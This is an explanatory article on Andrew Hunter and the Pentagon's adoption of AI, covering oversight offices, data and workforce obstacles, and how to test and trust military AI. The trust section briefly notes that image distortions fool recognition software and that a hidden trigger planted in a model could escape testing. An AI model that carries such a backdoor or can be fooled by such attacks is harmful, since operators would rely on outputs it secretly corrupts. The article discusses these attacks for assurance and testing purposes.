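# Andrew Hunter on Pentagon AI adoption and trust in military AI

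## Who is Andrew Hunter, and which Pentagon offices were in charge of AI?

Andrew P. Hunter is an American specialist in defense acquisition, the process by which the military defines, develops, tests, buys and maintains equipment and software. From February 2022 to January 2025 he was the US Air Force's chief weapons buyer, and had to deal with obstacles to military use of artificial intelligence (AI) that he had earlier described as an outside analyst. Before that he spent about seven years at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, where he co-wrote a 2018 report on what the government would need before it could make good use of AI.

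His small record on AI consists of the 2018 report, a 2019 radio interview, written answers to the Senate before his confirmation, and speeches and testimony while in office. Much of his other writing at CSIS was about arms exports, supply chains, contracting rules and military suppliers.

### From Congress to the Air Force

Hunter graduated from Harvard in 1994 and went to work in the House of Representatives the same year. According to the U.S. Air Force's official biography, he handled military legislation for Representative John Spratt until 1999 and then national security appropriations for Representative Norman Dicks until 2005. He also earned a master's degree in applied economics from Johns Hopkins during that time. From 2005 to 2011 he worked for the House Armed Services Committee, where he led the policy staff and covered acquisition policy, the defense industry, technology transfers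 and export controls.

Hunter moved to the Pentagon in 2011 as chief of staff to Ashton Carter and then to Frank Kendall, who successively held the department's top acquisition post. Next, before he began writing about the military's slower buying process, he directed the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell, an office that gets equipment to troops with an urgent operational need. He started that job in 2012 according to the Air Force, but in 2013 according to the guest biography in Federal News Network's *Interviews with leaders* (2019).

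He left for CSIS in late 2014 to become a senior fellow and director of its Defense-Industrial Initiatives Group. There he wrote the 2018 report with Lindsey Sheppard and others. In June 2019 he discussed it on a radio program with Zachary Lemnios, an IBM research executive who had once led research and engineering at the Pentagon. He took office at the Air Force on February 7, 2022, and left in January 2025. According to CSIS, he has since run his own consultancy, Pax Per Consortia Strategies. CSIS also lists him as a non-resident senior adviser.

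### What the Air Force post controls

The job covered more than 550 acquisition programs and over $60 billion a year. While Hunter held it, the podcast hosts Benitez and Chapman interviewed him about the B-21 bomber, the Sentinel intercontinental missile, the E-7 radar plane and the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet designed to fly with crewed fighters. As a nominee, Hunter had described the post's legal duties in his replies to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Mr. Andrew Hunter*. The holder enforces acquisition rules across the service, manages its science and technology program and leads the acquisition workforce. For many programs, the holder also decides whether work may move to the next stage.

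Other people make several of the decisions a program depends on. Air Force commanders say what the force needs, financial and planning staff assemble the budget request, and Congress approves the money. Independent testers judge whether the product works, and for major programs an agency outside the Air Force makes its own cost estimate. Congress had also created a separate assistant secretary for space acquisition, so Hunter was to be responsible for Space Force programs only until the Senate confirmed someone to that post. An acquisition chief who wants faster software can change contracts, training and the way programs run, but he can't shorten the budget cycle on his own.

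### How the military buys a system

Buying starts with a requirement. Operators describe a problem, and staff turn it into a specification, such as a range, a speed or, for software that picks out vehicles in drone video, the share of vehicles it must find. The service then asks for money in a request that its planners start drafting well over a year before the money arrives. Congress votes the funds for stated purposes. An effort with its own approved place in the military budget is called a program of record. A prototype without that status depends on whatever short-term money its backers can find.

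Once the money is available, a program office awards a contract and a company builds the system, with reviews of cost, schedule and risk along the way. If the system passes testing, the military service buys it in quantity, issues it to units and maintains it, often for decades.

This order of events suits an aircraft, because its design mostly settles before production, so a test of an early one is good evidence about the hundredth. But suppose an adversary repaints its trucks and the developers retrain the vehicle-finding program in two weeks. Crews are then using a version that hasn't been through the formal test, and the requirement, which may be three years old, perhaps doesn't mention the trucks that matter now. Updates are also hard to fund, because Congress generally votes development, purchase and maintenance money separately, and a software update involves some of each. If every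 update has to repeat the whole sequence, the software will always arrive out of date, but if none does, the original test gradually stops being evidence about what crews are using.

Before he took office, Hunter told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Air Force must be able to upgrade software "in weeks and months, not years". He also described a "valley of death" between new technology and programs of record, and named the lengthy budget process as one of the challenges. He wrote that the Air Force needed authority to take immediate advantage of technical advances.

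Congress had already created some alternatives to the standard sequence. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2016 created "middle tier" acquisition, for rapid prototyping and fielding. Hunter valued it but said its usefulness depended on how the service used it. "Other transactions" are agreements outside the main federal contracting rules. They make it easier for companies new to defense to take part and let a successful prototype go into production without a new competition. Hunter stressed that these agreements work only if the staff who write them have experience with them.

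The committee also asked how to write realistic specifications in fast-moving fields such as AI. Hunter recommended keeping buyers in close contact with operators, and he favored open systems architecture, in which standard interfaces let the military replace one part of a system without rebuilding the rest. Hunter gave these answers as a nominee, and many begin with "if confirmed", so they give a decent idea of the problems he saw but are weak evidence of what he would do about them.

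### Testing, assurance and trust

Test and evaluation is the military's formal trial of whether a system meets its specification and works in realistic use. Developmental testing happens while engineers are still building the system. In operational testing, the kind of people who will use the system try it out. The committee asked Hunter when, if ever, the Air Force should buy a weapon that testing had not shown to be effective. He did not name a case, but answered that "rigorous independent test and evaluation" was among the department's most critical capabilities. He added that testers can signal when the department should consider dropping an accelerated program that will not meet its requirements.

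Verification checks that a system was built to its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. Suppose the specification for the vehicle-finding program requires it to find 95 percent of the vehicles in a set of test videos. If it does, it passes verification. But if crews then discover that the vehicles it misses are the ones under camouflage nets, which they most want to find, it has failed validation.

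Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. It includes test results, facts about the training data, limits on where crews may use the software, and a plan for checking each new version.

Trust is a user's willingness to rely on the system, and it can be higher or lower than the system's assurance justifies. A pilot may switch off a well-tested program after one false alarm, or rely on a poorly tested one because it worked last week. A survey showing that pilots like a system is therefore not evidence that it is safe.

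Officials use the word "trust" more loosely than this. In 2026 the website of the CDAO, the Pentagon's central AI office, listed secure and responsible systems, human decision-makers and open architecture under the heading of trust. Those may be good reasons to rely on a system, but a crew could have all of them and still not use it.

### The Pentagon's central AI office, 2018 to 2026

The Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) under its chief information officer on June 27, 2018, a few months before Hunter's report came out. The center was meant to move AI from development into operational use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the JAIC was to coordinate every Pentagon AI project costing more than $15 million a year and run large projects of its own in areas such as disaster relief,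 troops' health, business processes and predictive maintenance (using data to work out when a part will fail).

The JAIC coordinated other people's projects, which gave it limited influence. Its first director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, said it needed more staff, cloud computing and new authority to buy things, according to the trade outlet Breaking Defense. A RAND Corporation study that the JAIC had commissioned recommended giving it more power over the services' future budgets. AI spending was so scattered that nobody could be sure how much of it was in the 2020 appropriations.

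The Army, Navy and Air Force remained in charge of AI for weapons. According to Defense Daily, Shanahan's successor, Lieutenant General Michael Groen, said the services developed or led most of the AI that runs specific systems, while the JAIC focused on helping commanders make decisions and holding the services to ethical standards. That made the Air Force's acquisition chief, a job Hunter later held, responsible for the AI in the service's jets.

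In December 2021 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to succeed the JAIC, which it absorbed in 2022. The CDAO also took in the Defense Digital Service (a team of software specialists), the chief data officer and Advana, a data analysis platform. The new office was meant to put data, software and AI under one official who would report directly to the deputy secretary. A memo of February 1, 2022, six days before Hunter took office, assigned the CDAO to write AI strategy and policy, remove barriers to adoption, build shared digital infrastructure and spread proven tools.

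In his written answers to the Senate, Hunter discusses the Defense Digital Service and two other innovation offices but does not mention the JAIC. No substantial written remark by him about the JAIC has turned up elsewhere.

The DoD Inspector General planned to evaluate both the CDAO's policy work and its buying of AI, but found that strategy and policy needed action first and limited its November 2024 evaluation to those. In August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The CDAO (2025) said the move would speed up the adoption of AI across the department. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Feinberg also gave Michael 60 days to produce an AI strategy and three months to propose changes to the CDAO's charter.

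The Congressional Research Service called the move "an effective demotion". Shanahan thought it would lead the military to think AI was not a priority. An earlier case supported his view. Senior officials had reportedly found that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, lost influence when it reported to the same under secretary, and Congress later required the unit's director to report directly to the secretary of defense. Supporters of the move argued that putting research and deployment under one official would get AI from the laboratory to the battlefield sooner.

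Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further in the same direction in January 2026. In the *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* (DoW stands for Department of War, the department's new secondary name), he put the CDAO, the Defense Innovation Unit and several other research bodies under Michael's leadership. Shanahan liked the rationale but told Breaking Defense that he expected friction because the lines between the offices were blurred. By May, Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting deputy head and so not a neutral source, was saying in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the new arrangement let his office move much more quickly. The CDAO reported a million users in 2026 for GenAI.mil, its site for generative AI tools, which shows that it could distribute office software widely but is weak evidence of how fast AI reaches weapons.

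In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and on November 13 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, which Cameron Stanley leads. Its programs, including the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform, continue, as do its solicitations and partnerships, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Maven is command and intelligence software built by the company Palantir, and Pentagon leaders have directed that it become a program of record.

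It is harder to find out who is responsible for what. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the redesigned website named only Stanley and Mapes, and Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who ran Maven. The office also does not write all of the department's AI rules. The chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, issued the guidance on AI-assisted software development that took effect on September 8 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the office charged since 2022 with overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

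## What did Hunter say at CSIS was keeping the Pentagon from adopting AI?

In November 2018 Hunter, Sheppard, Robert Karlen and Leonardo Balieiro argued in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* that enthusiasm for AI had distracted both government and business from building the things AI depends on. They called those things an "AI ecosystem" and thought it crucial to successful adoption.

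They reasoned from a limit of AI systems at the time, which worked on the particular problem their developers had trained them for. Progress in one field was very hard to carry over even to closely related ones. A program that finds trucks in drone video of a desert may miss them in a forest, because every truck it learned from had sand behind it. Lisa Porter, a Pentagon research official, also said in the U.S. Army's *Artificial intelligence experts address getting capabilities to warfighters* that systems trained on one type of data "typically do not perform well" on another. So the Pentagon couldn't buy one good system and issue it everywhere. Each new use would need its own data, people who understood both the data and the job, and money to keep adjusting the system.

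This argument depends on the assumption that trained models transfer badly between AI projects but tools, data systems and skills transfer fairly well. If nothing carried over, a shared supporting structure would be pointless. There was some evidence for this assumption. Shanahan (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, told senators that the JAIC was reusing tools from Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analyzing drone video, to help federal agencies respond to wildfires and hurricanes.

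The ecosystem has four parts:

- skilled workers, and managers who understand the technology
- the means to capture, handle and use data
- a technical basis for trust, security and reliability
- the investment and policy that AI needs to develop

On the project's web page, *Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, the CSIS researchers called most organizations "woefully underinvested" in these supports and compared the shortfall to a debt that an organization has to pay before it can adopt AI. The comparison helps explain why the problem persists, since an organization has to pay to clean up ten years of maintenance records before it has an AI system to show for it.

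It's hard to tell how much of this was Hunter's own thinking. He directed the project, which drew on a series of roundtables. A Thales press release credits him with the point about enthusiasm and the list of four parts, but both also appear almost word for word in the report's summary. The best printed source for his own words is an interview he gave shortly after the launch event, which INFORMS, the analysts' professional society, published in *Nurturing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). His radio program with Lemnios that June covered where the national security agencies were adopting AI, what an AI ecosystem is and how government could improve its own, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Andrew Hunter, CSIS and Zach Lemnios, IBM on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

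Thales USA, the American arm of a French defense and electronics company, paid for the report. Thales sells AI, and two of the recommendations, to engage industry broadly and to draw on partner nations' resources, would suit a foreign-owned supplier. But the funding doesn't seem to have shaped the main diagnosis, because others were reaching it too. The Department of Defense's 2019 paper *Campaign for an AI Ready Force* has a similar list: people, data, technological infrastructure and organizational design.

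### Data

Bad data can end a project before anyone chooses an algorithm. Suppose the Air Force wants to predict when the fuel pumps on its transport planes will fail. The sensor readings are in one database, sorted by flight, and the repair records are in another, sorted by aircraft, so someone has to match them. Many of the repair entries show only that a mechanic replaced the pump, not whether it had failed or was due for replacement. The program then has no reliable examples of failure to learn from, whichever algorithm it uses. Records from the planes' hardest missions are probably the most useful, but they may be off limits if those missions were secret.

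In his interview with INFORMS, Hunter was most concerned about restricted data. He said that classified datasets tend to be "highly protected, managed in siloed organizations", and that training AI would take much more openness and sharing. He thought the United States "may be on the wrong side of the openness issue". He said the Chinese government could combine its data freely, while Americans were more protective of privacy, though they let companies gather "an astonishing amount of personal data".

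The comparison with China is the weakest part of his case. He gave no evidence of how well Chinese agencies share data, and a government can own many records without having matched or labeled them. Pooling secret data also gives a spy more to steal from one place. Sheppard, writing alone in The Hill's *AI is a national security priority*, described the task as balancing security and access.

Project Maven had a much easier start. Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work set it up in April 2017 with six people, who had six months from receiving money to get modern image recognition into a combat zone. According to Allen (2017) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, outside experts had advised the Pentagon to pick a narrow problem with plenty of data, where an occasional mistake wouldn't be a disaster. Officials chose spotting objects in drone video. One drone could produce many terabytes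 a day, and a team of analysts working around the clock could review only a fraction of it. By early December 2017 analysts were using Maven's first algorithms in the fight against ISIS. The project cost about $70 million.

Sheppard attributed this success to an "existing trove of data" and good timing, since image recognition had just become good enough. But Allen reported that people had to label more than 150,000 images by hand to make the first training sets, and the team hoped to reach a million within weeks. The team also had to build its own computing clusters, because the Pentagon's existing cloud services weren't designed for training AI. Thales's summary of the report's main findings lists database management and information integration, but not computing power.

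Allen gave more of the credit to the team's practice of showing early versions to drone analysts, who quickly pointed out when the developers were on the wrong track. His verdict of "frankly incredible success" came only weeks after the first use. Still, the Pentagon's next choices suggest that officials had learned to look for data first. Shanahan told the Senate that the JAIC was starting its predictive maintenance work with H-60 helicopters, partly because there was enough data on them to train algorithms.

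The Air Force still had data problems after Hunter left office. In September 2025 Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the service's battle network programs, said incompatible data formats were among his toughest problems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. He said collections of hardware and software, each with its own owner, were "all over the place". Major General Michele Edmondson, who was responsible for communications and cyber systems, said the service struggled with data integrity and needed to share and combine more data.

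Secrecy rules are also still a problem. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes an October memo that attributed "dysfunction" to outdated classification and declassification procedures. The pilot covers the handling of sensitive information in general, so it only indirectly supports Hunter's complaint about training data.

The Air Force's own plans closely resemble the 2018 report. In its AI strategy, cleared for publication in April 2026, the Department of the Air Force (2026) promised data that people can find, trust and feed straight into AI systems. It also plans to supply synthetic data and pretrained models, which can cut how much data a project has to label by hand. The strategy covers what the service wants and why, but leaves the methods to a later implementation plan. It therefore shows that Air Force leaders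 accept the report's diagnosis, but it isn't evidence that they've fixed anything.

### People

Hunter and his co-authors wanted the government to reform its hiring rules and speed up security clearances for its own staff and contractors. The hiring and clearance problems make each other worse. A data scientist without a clearance can't see the classified data the job involves, while a commercial employer can put the same person to work at once.

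At the launch event, Erin Hawley of DataRobot, a machine learning company, suggested using AI on the clearance backlog. Software could learn from past decisions and sort applicants into those likely to pass and those who needed a closer look. Hawley was describing her own company's product, and software trained this way would copy any mistakes in the old decisions.

The authors thought hiring programmers wouldn't be enough, because AI needed both technical skill and knowledge of the subject. In the fuel pump example, a mechanic may know that crews often swap the pump while they're fixing something else nearby. A programmer who doesn't know this will count those swaps as failures, and the mechanic may not realize that the habit matters when building a computer model.

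Maven is a good example of the mixture, though perhaps not of the need to hire AI experts everywhere. Allen noted that none of its six founders was an expert in AI or even in computer science. Their first job was to find experts in companies and universities and bring them together with the military's drone analysts.

Sheppard took the workforce argument further in The Hill, where she called for agencies to pay for training and fellowships and then give people somewhere to use what they had learned. Her example was the Air Force, which was starting to treat programming languages like foreign languages, with extra pay and suitable postings for skilled coders. Shanahan testified that neither recruitment nor money would bring enough change until many more people in the services understood how to put AI into operation.

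By 2026 the Department of the Air Force had adopted the point about mixed teams. In its strategy, it called the idea that AI belongs with information technology a "common misperception" and warned that confining AI expertise to the IT department could cut projects off from the people who know the work. It promised basic AI training for everyone and clearer career paths for specialists.

Specialists are still scarce. Edmondson told the 2025 conference that the service's new data analytics career field was a good idea but "a very small core subset of human beings". A year later, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* found that the Pentagon's oversight of responsible AI was also short of staff. The shortages are in quite different jobs, and neither is a measure of the military's AI workforce as a whole.

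### Money and suppliers

The authors recommended changing how the government budgets for software so that programs could keep revising it. Machine learning makes that change more pressing. According to Thales's summary, they thought users would succeed only by experimenting and learning from poor early results. But a program manager may have to defend a mediocre first version to the people deciding next year's budget.

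Sheppard wrote in The Hill that AI's share of the defense budget had grown over the previous four or five years, even as the share for research and development as a whole had dropped, so a lack of money for AI wasn't obviously the problem. She objected to buying rules that treated software as interchangeable with hardware, even though hardware takes years to develop and software moves on "a scale of weeks and months". Hunter later used nearly the same words in his answers to the Senate.

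The 2026 strategy contains little that would change this. The Department of the Air Force wants faster software updates and has told its data and AI board to focus on removing barriers. It can send the hardest cases to a Pentagon-wide Barrier Removal Board, but that board can waive only requirements that aren't in law, so it can't change how Congress appropriates money.

The report advised the government to diversify its suppliers by working with small and medium-sized data science firms as well as the big technology and defense companies, because nobody could know where the breakthroughs would come from. It also recommended paying for early research that companies might not find profitable. Hunter told INFORMS that people shouldn't limit their imaginations "to the way machine learning is done today", and that diversifying was the only way to get machine learning that suited military problems.

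### What general-purpose models changed

Machine learning has since changed in a way that weakens the report's starting point. For office work, at least, AI transfers between tasks much better than the report suggested. A large language model can summarize a contract, draft an email and write code without a separate set of labeled examples for each task. The Department of the Air Force now wants to give all its personnel a general-purpose assistant.

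Results from military work are more mixed. In an Air Force experiment that Air & Space Forces Magazine described in 2025, an algorithm produced a plan of attack in 10 seconds, while a person took 16 minutes. But some of the algorithm's plans weren't usable, including one to use infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather.

*Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) gives more recent accounts from two officials. In November, Army intelligence adviser Paul Damchik said that automated target recognition had "really earned its place" and taken a huge burden off analysts. AI also helped them search data, but Damchik said that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today". Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, found AI most useful for taking over low-value tasks, and singled out personnel and logistics management. Both officials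 were describing the tools their own organizations had, so their remarks don't show whether analysis is too hard for the best current models or whether the Army hasn't yet given those models the data and connections they'd need.

Maven began with drone video and now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. This growth isn't strong evidence against the claim that AI transfers poorly, because the Maven Smart System, a platform where people can work with many kinds of data, spread to new uses, while the program that recognizes trucks did not. That fits the ecosystem argument rather well. Hunter had told INFORMS that AI on its own was limited and that people who could integrate it into broader systems could do more. He thought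 this looked like "a market opportunity", and Palantir has since taken it. The user count comes from a Pentagon official and doesn't show whether anyone's decisions have improved.

Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analyzing data, according to Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Broader licensing took effect on October 1, and Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reported that the Marine Corps was extending access across the service. Replacing many systems with one should help with the silos Hunter complained about, but it also makes the military depend on one company for much of its work, a risk that the report's main findings don't cover.

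The same is true of the models. In 2018, Hunter and his co-authors wanted to spread bets because the winners were unknown, but the Department of the Air Force now gives priority to partnerships with "frontier AI laboratories", the companies that build the most advanced models. It also prefers suppliers that let it use their models for any lawful purpose, so that US law and not "arbitrary private-sector policy" sets the limits. That preference makes sense only if a supplier's terms of use can get in the way of a military project. Hunter and his co-authors saw that the country relied on private AI companies and wanted to protect them from attack and harmful investment, but they don't seem to have expected that the companies might one day be able to refuse the Pentagon.

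## What did Hunter think it takes to trust a military AI system?

Hunter and colleagues counted a technical basis for trust among the things AI depends on, because good data, skilled people and steady funding can still produce a system that nobody is willing to use. Thales's summary of their 2018 report lists three findings about trust: an organization has to be able to trust the algorithm, the data and the outcomes; how much transparency a system needs depends on its use; and users have to understand how somebody could fool it. These findings are mostly about assurance and less about whether a crew will rely on a system.

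### Algorithm, data and outcome

For example, software that counts aircraft in satellite images of foreign airfields might shrink each image before searching it, to save time. An airliner would still be easy to see, but a small fighter would be only a few gray dots, and more training wouldn't bring back the lost detail. That is a fault in the algorithm, and engineers could find it by studying how the program works.

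Even if they fix it, the program may have learned only from summer images, none of which show an aircraft with snow on its wings. Or the people who labeled the images may have marked tankers as bombers, in which case the algorithm works as designed but learns the mistake.

Outcomes, the answers analysts get in real work, are easy to measure badly. Ryan Lewis, who joined Hunter on the panel at the report's launch, worked at CosmiQ Works, a lab that applied machine learning to satellite and aerial images. He told INFORMS that people had to choose a measure that suited the application as well as build a model. If 99 out of 100 image squares contain no aircraft, a program that never reports one is right 99 percent of the time but useless for finding aircraft.

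Checking one of the three doesn't cover the others. If the test images are also from summer, the program will score very well on the test and then fail in December.

The same program can need much more transparency in one use than in another. An analyst who uses it to decide which images to open first can see whether the aircraft are there, and doesn't need to know how the program found them. But if a commander uses it to pick targets and nobody has time to check its choices, someone should know whether it recognizes a bomber by its wings or by the fuel trucks that usually park beside it. This position seems sensible, because requiring every system to be explainable would rule out many useful ones. It is harder to apply when a program that the Air Force bought to sort images is later used to help build a target list.

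Sheppard pointed out in The Hill that slight distortions to an image had fooled this kind of software in numerous cases. An analyst who knows that a painted pattern might hide an aircraft can check a radar image too. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study that Air Force leaders had requested, found that most research assumed an attacker with free access to the model, which ordinary military security should prevent. But it warned that someone could plant a hidden trigger in a model, and that the best available tests might not find it before it was activated. Defenses against known attacks didn't work on new ones, and making a model harder to fool often made it less accurate. Testing can't remove the problem, so users need to know about it.

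### Why the government had to supply the tools

Hunter and his co-authors thought the government should develop tools to verify and explain AI systems. They thought companies would neglect technology that didn't pay off quickly, and that many government uses needed unusually high reliability. A company can make good money from a photo app that mislabels one picture in 50, and would gain little by spending years on a way to prove an error rate of one in 100,000. A company also can't test its software on secret images unless the government provides them.

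Companies have since done more than this argument suggests. Self-driving car makers, which had strong commercial reasons to worry about safety, built simulators, test fleets and systems for retraining their models. But the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) concluded that the Air Force couldn't use the commercial tools unmodified. Many rely on a fast, constant connection to the cloud, which units near the fighting may not have.

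Language models are a similar case. In December 2025, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan reported in CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* that the number of studies benchmarking these models had grown from 54 to 8,208 in three years. Only about 2 percent dealt with defense, and most of those were about cyberattacks and biosecurity. Jensen and Atalan searched public preprints, so they would have missed any secret tests. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, argued in the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that four commercial models the Pentagon was taking up would probably fall short of the usual standards for critical military uses.

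In March 2026 the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose software that could test any vendor's model against criteria the government sets, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*. The agencies also wanted ways to create benchmarks for secret and top secret work. Companies would build the tools, but only because the government had asked for them, so the 2018 argument holds up fairly well here.

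### What Hunter said about testing in 2021 and 2023

Hunter called independent testing critical and told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2021 that Congress should see the results. He also thought AI and autonomous systems "may soon" require more investment in testing. He acknowledged that he had worked little with the Air Force's laboratories and test centers.

Hunter named no circumstances for buying unproven weapons. He may have thought there weren't any, or he may have been avoiding a commitment, as nominees often do. The frequent software upgrades he wanted raise the same question, because the Air Force would have to test each one very quickly or accept some that it hadn't fully tested. He didn't tell the committee which he preferred.

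By March 2023, after a year in office, he had a more practical answer. At a symposium recorded in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watch, Read* (2023), the moderator asked how to update the software on equipment already in service. Hunter wanted airworthiness certification, the formal judgment that an aircraft is safe to fly, to happen "as you write, not as a big bang at the end", so that certifiers could review code while programmers were still working on it. He wanted to automate tests wherever possible. When a test had to happen in real life, he thought the program should schedule it and get the results back fast enough for the programmers to respond. He thought the service had made a lot of progress but still had work to do.

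Hunter was talking about software in general, and his method suits ordinary code better than machine learning. An engineer who changes a fuel gauge display can show that the landing gear code hasn't changed. But retraining a neural network can change millions of its internal numbers, and nobody can point to the part that needs a new review, so the certifier has to rely much more on retesting the whole network.

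### How many tests would be enough?

David Sparrow of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that advises the Pentagon, raised this problem when he appeared with Hunter in 2018. He told INFORMS that if artillery rounds must fail less than once in 10 million shots, nobody can fire 100 million of them to check. Testers instead need a theory of which conditions would stress the rounds most, and Sparrow said there was no such theory for AI.

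A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not Hunter's, gives an idea of the scale. Suppose the Air Force wants to show that a program fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure would be $0.999^n$. For 95 percent confidence, testers need enough clean trials that such a lucky run would happen no more than 5 percent of the time:

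$$0.999^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

That's about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 4,700. To show a failure rate below one in a million, testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

For the aircraft-counting program, Hunter's automated tests would help a lot, since a computer can process 3,000 labeled images quickly. The hard part is finding 3,000 independent images, because a hundred pictures of the same airfield on the same afternoon provide little more evidence than one. Testing software that flies a jet takes much longer if it requires real flights. According to the National Academies, the 412th Test Wing at Edwards Air Force Base flies a little over 1,900 test missions a year. If each flight counted as one trial, 3,000 trials would take up all of the wing's test missions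 for about a year and a half. Simulated flights are much cheaper, but testers also have to show that the simulator is realistic.

If developers change the model, they may have to repeat the 3,000 trials. They can reuse the old test images, but they will gradually tune the program to those images, perhaps unintentionally, and each reuse will make a good score weaker evidence that the program works. They therefore have to keep paying for new test data, which is a good reason to think Hunter was right about investment.

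A design that NVIDIA, the chip company, described to the National Academies committee might reduce the number of trials needed. It pairs a neural network with ordinary rule-based software, and a third component chooses between their answers. If each of the two fails once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, they'll fail together only once in a million uses. Testers could then run thousands of trials of each part instead of millions of trials of the whole system. But two neural networks may both fail on the same snowy airfield, in which case their failures aren't independent, and there is no known way to work out how often they would fail together.

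### Testing after the software is in use

The 2023 study found that the Air Force wasn't ready for any of this. The National Academies committee described the Air Force's AI testing as ad hoc and found no standard process for testing or maintaining AI. One speaker told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this."

The committee considered a hypothetical AI program that passed every test in the Air Force's usual sequence, and found that the unit receiving it would have neither the equipment nor the trained staff to monitor, retrain or recertify it. Hunter's remarks that March were about getting updates to crews faster, but someone also has to notice when a program needs an update. The committee wanted the Air Force to keep recording how its models performed in use, and to have a team attack them to find weaknesses.

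The committee also wanted a general or senior civilian with enough authority to change AI testing across the Air Force. In 2022 the Air Force had made a commander at Eglin Air Force Base its chief of AI test and operations, but the committee thought the position had too little authority to make those changes.

The committee wrote that aircrews start out trusting new equipment because the test community has earned their trust over 70 years. For AI it preferred the term "justified confidence", which grows with the evidence and can be high for one task and low for another. It took its definition of a trustworthy system from David Tate, also of the Institute for Defense Analyses. The system has to do its job dependably and avoid doing harm, and the people working with it have to use it correctly. Algorithm, data and outcome don't quite cover correct use. For example, a program may count aircraft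 well in summer, but analysts would be misusing it if they kept relying on it in the snow.

Jensen and Atalan proposed measuring this with "uplift studies", in which people do the same task with and without the AI and researchers compare the results. The aircraft counter might make fewer mistakes than an analyst but still be no help if checking its false alarms takes as much time as it saves. They also wanted tests in degraded conditions that imitate the stress of real operations. "Trust requires evidence," they wrote. They were announcing their own benchmarking project, so they had an interest in finding a shortage of benchmarks, but the National Academies had also found that the Air Force had no standard way to measure how well people and machines work together.

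### Who should decide what counts as trustworthy?

Morgan Plummer (2025), a former Army officer and Pentagon official, objected in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* to making technical assurance the standard. He thought engineers would ask for proof against every kind of tampering, and if that was unattainable, the Pentagon would invest heavily in "systems that can never be fully fielded". He also thought lawyers and compliance officers would ask for explanations mainly so that there was someone to blame. He wanted the people who use a system in combat to set the standard, and Congress to require an assessment of their trust before an AI system goes into production.

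The calculation above lends some support to his objection. If a new version comes out every month and each needs five months of trials, the Air Force will never field a current version.

Hunter might have agreed with part of this. He told the 2023 symposium that as a young congressional staffer he had tried to pass a law pairing every major program with a unit of real users. He praised the B-21 bomber program for working with operators throughout, and wanted more programs to do the same. But he had also told the Senate that independent testing was critical, whereas Plummer would make technical assurance secondary to operators' trust.

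The best reply is that operators need the testing too. Kane and Chaudhry argued in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that when nobody has worked out how a model fails, operators learn not to trust it and stop using it. Flournoy, Chefitz and Haines argued in *Building Trust Through Testing* that robust testing would speed up deployment. Plummer himself wants to know whether a system works on a poor network and fails gracefully, and finding that out reliably would take testers. A crew that has used a program 100 times without a failure can be 95 percent confident only that it fails less than about 3 percent of the time.

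Operators can also trust a system too much. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the batteries' largely automatic mode had conditioned their operators to trust them unconditionally, so the Patriot might well have passed Plummer's assessment. It had also been tested for decades. Its crews needed to know when its assumptions no longer held, which is close to what Hunter and his co-authors wanted users to know about being fooled.

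Kane and Chaudhry accepted that some checks were too slow. A security review of a network system can take 12 to 18 months, by which time the developers may have replaced the model, so they would grant provisional approval and keep monitoring. They would not relax the separate test of whether the model performs its task. In a 2024 Army evaluation, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and Kane and Chaudhry found no newer public figures.

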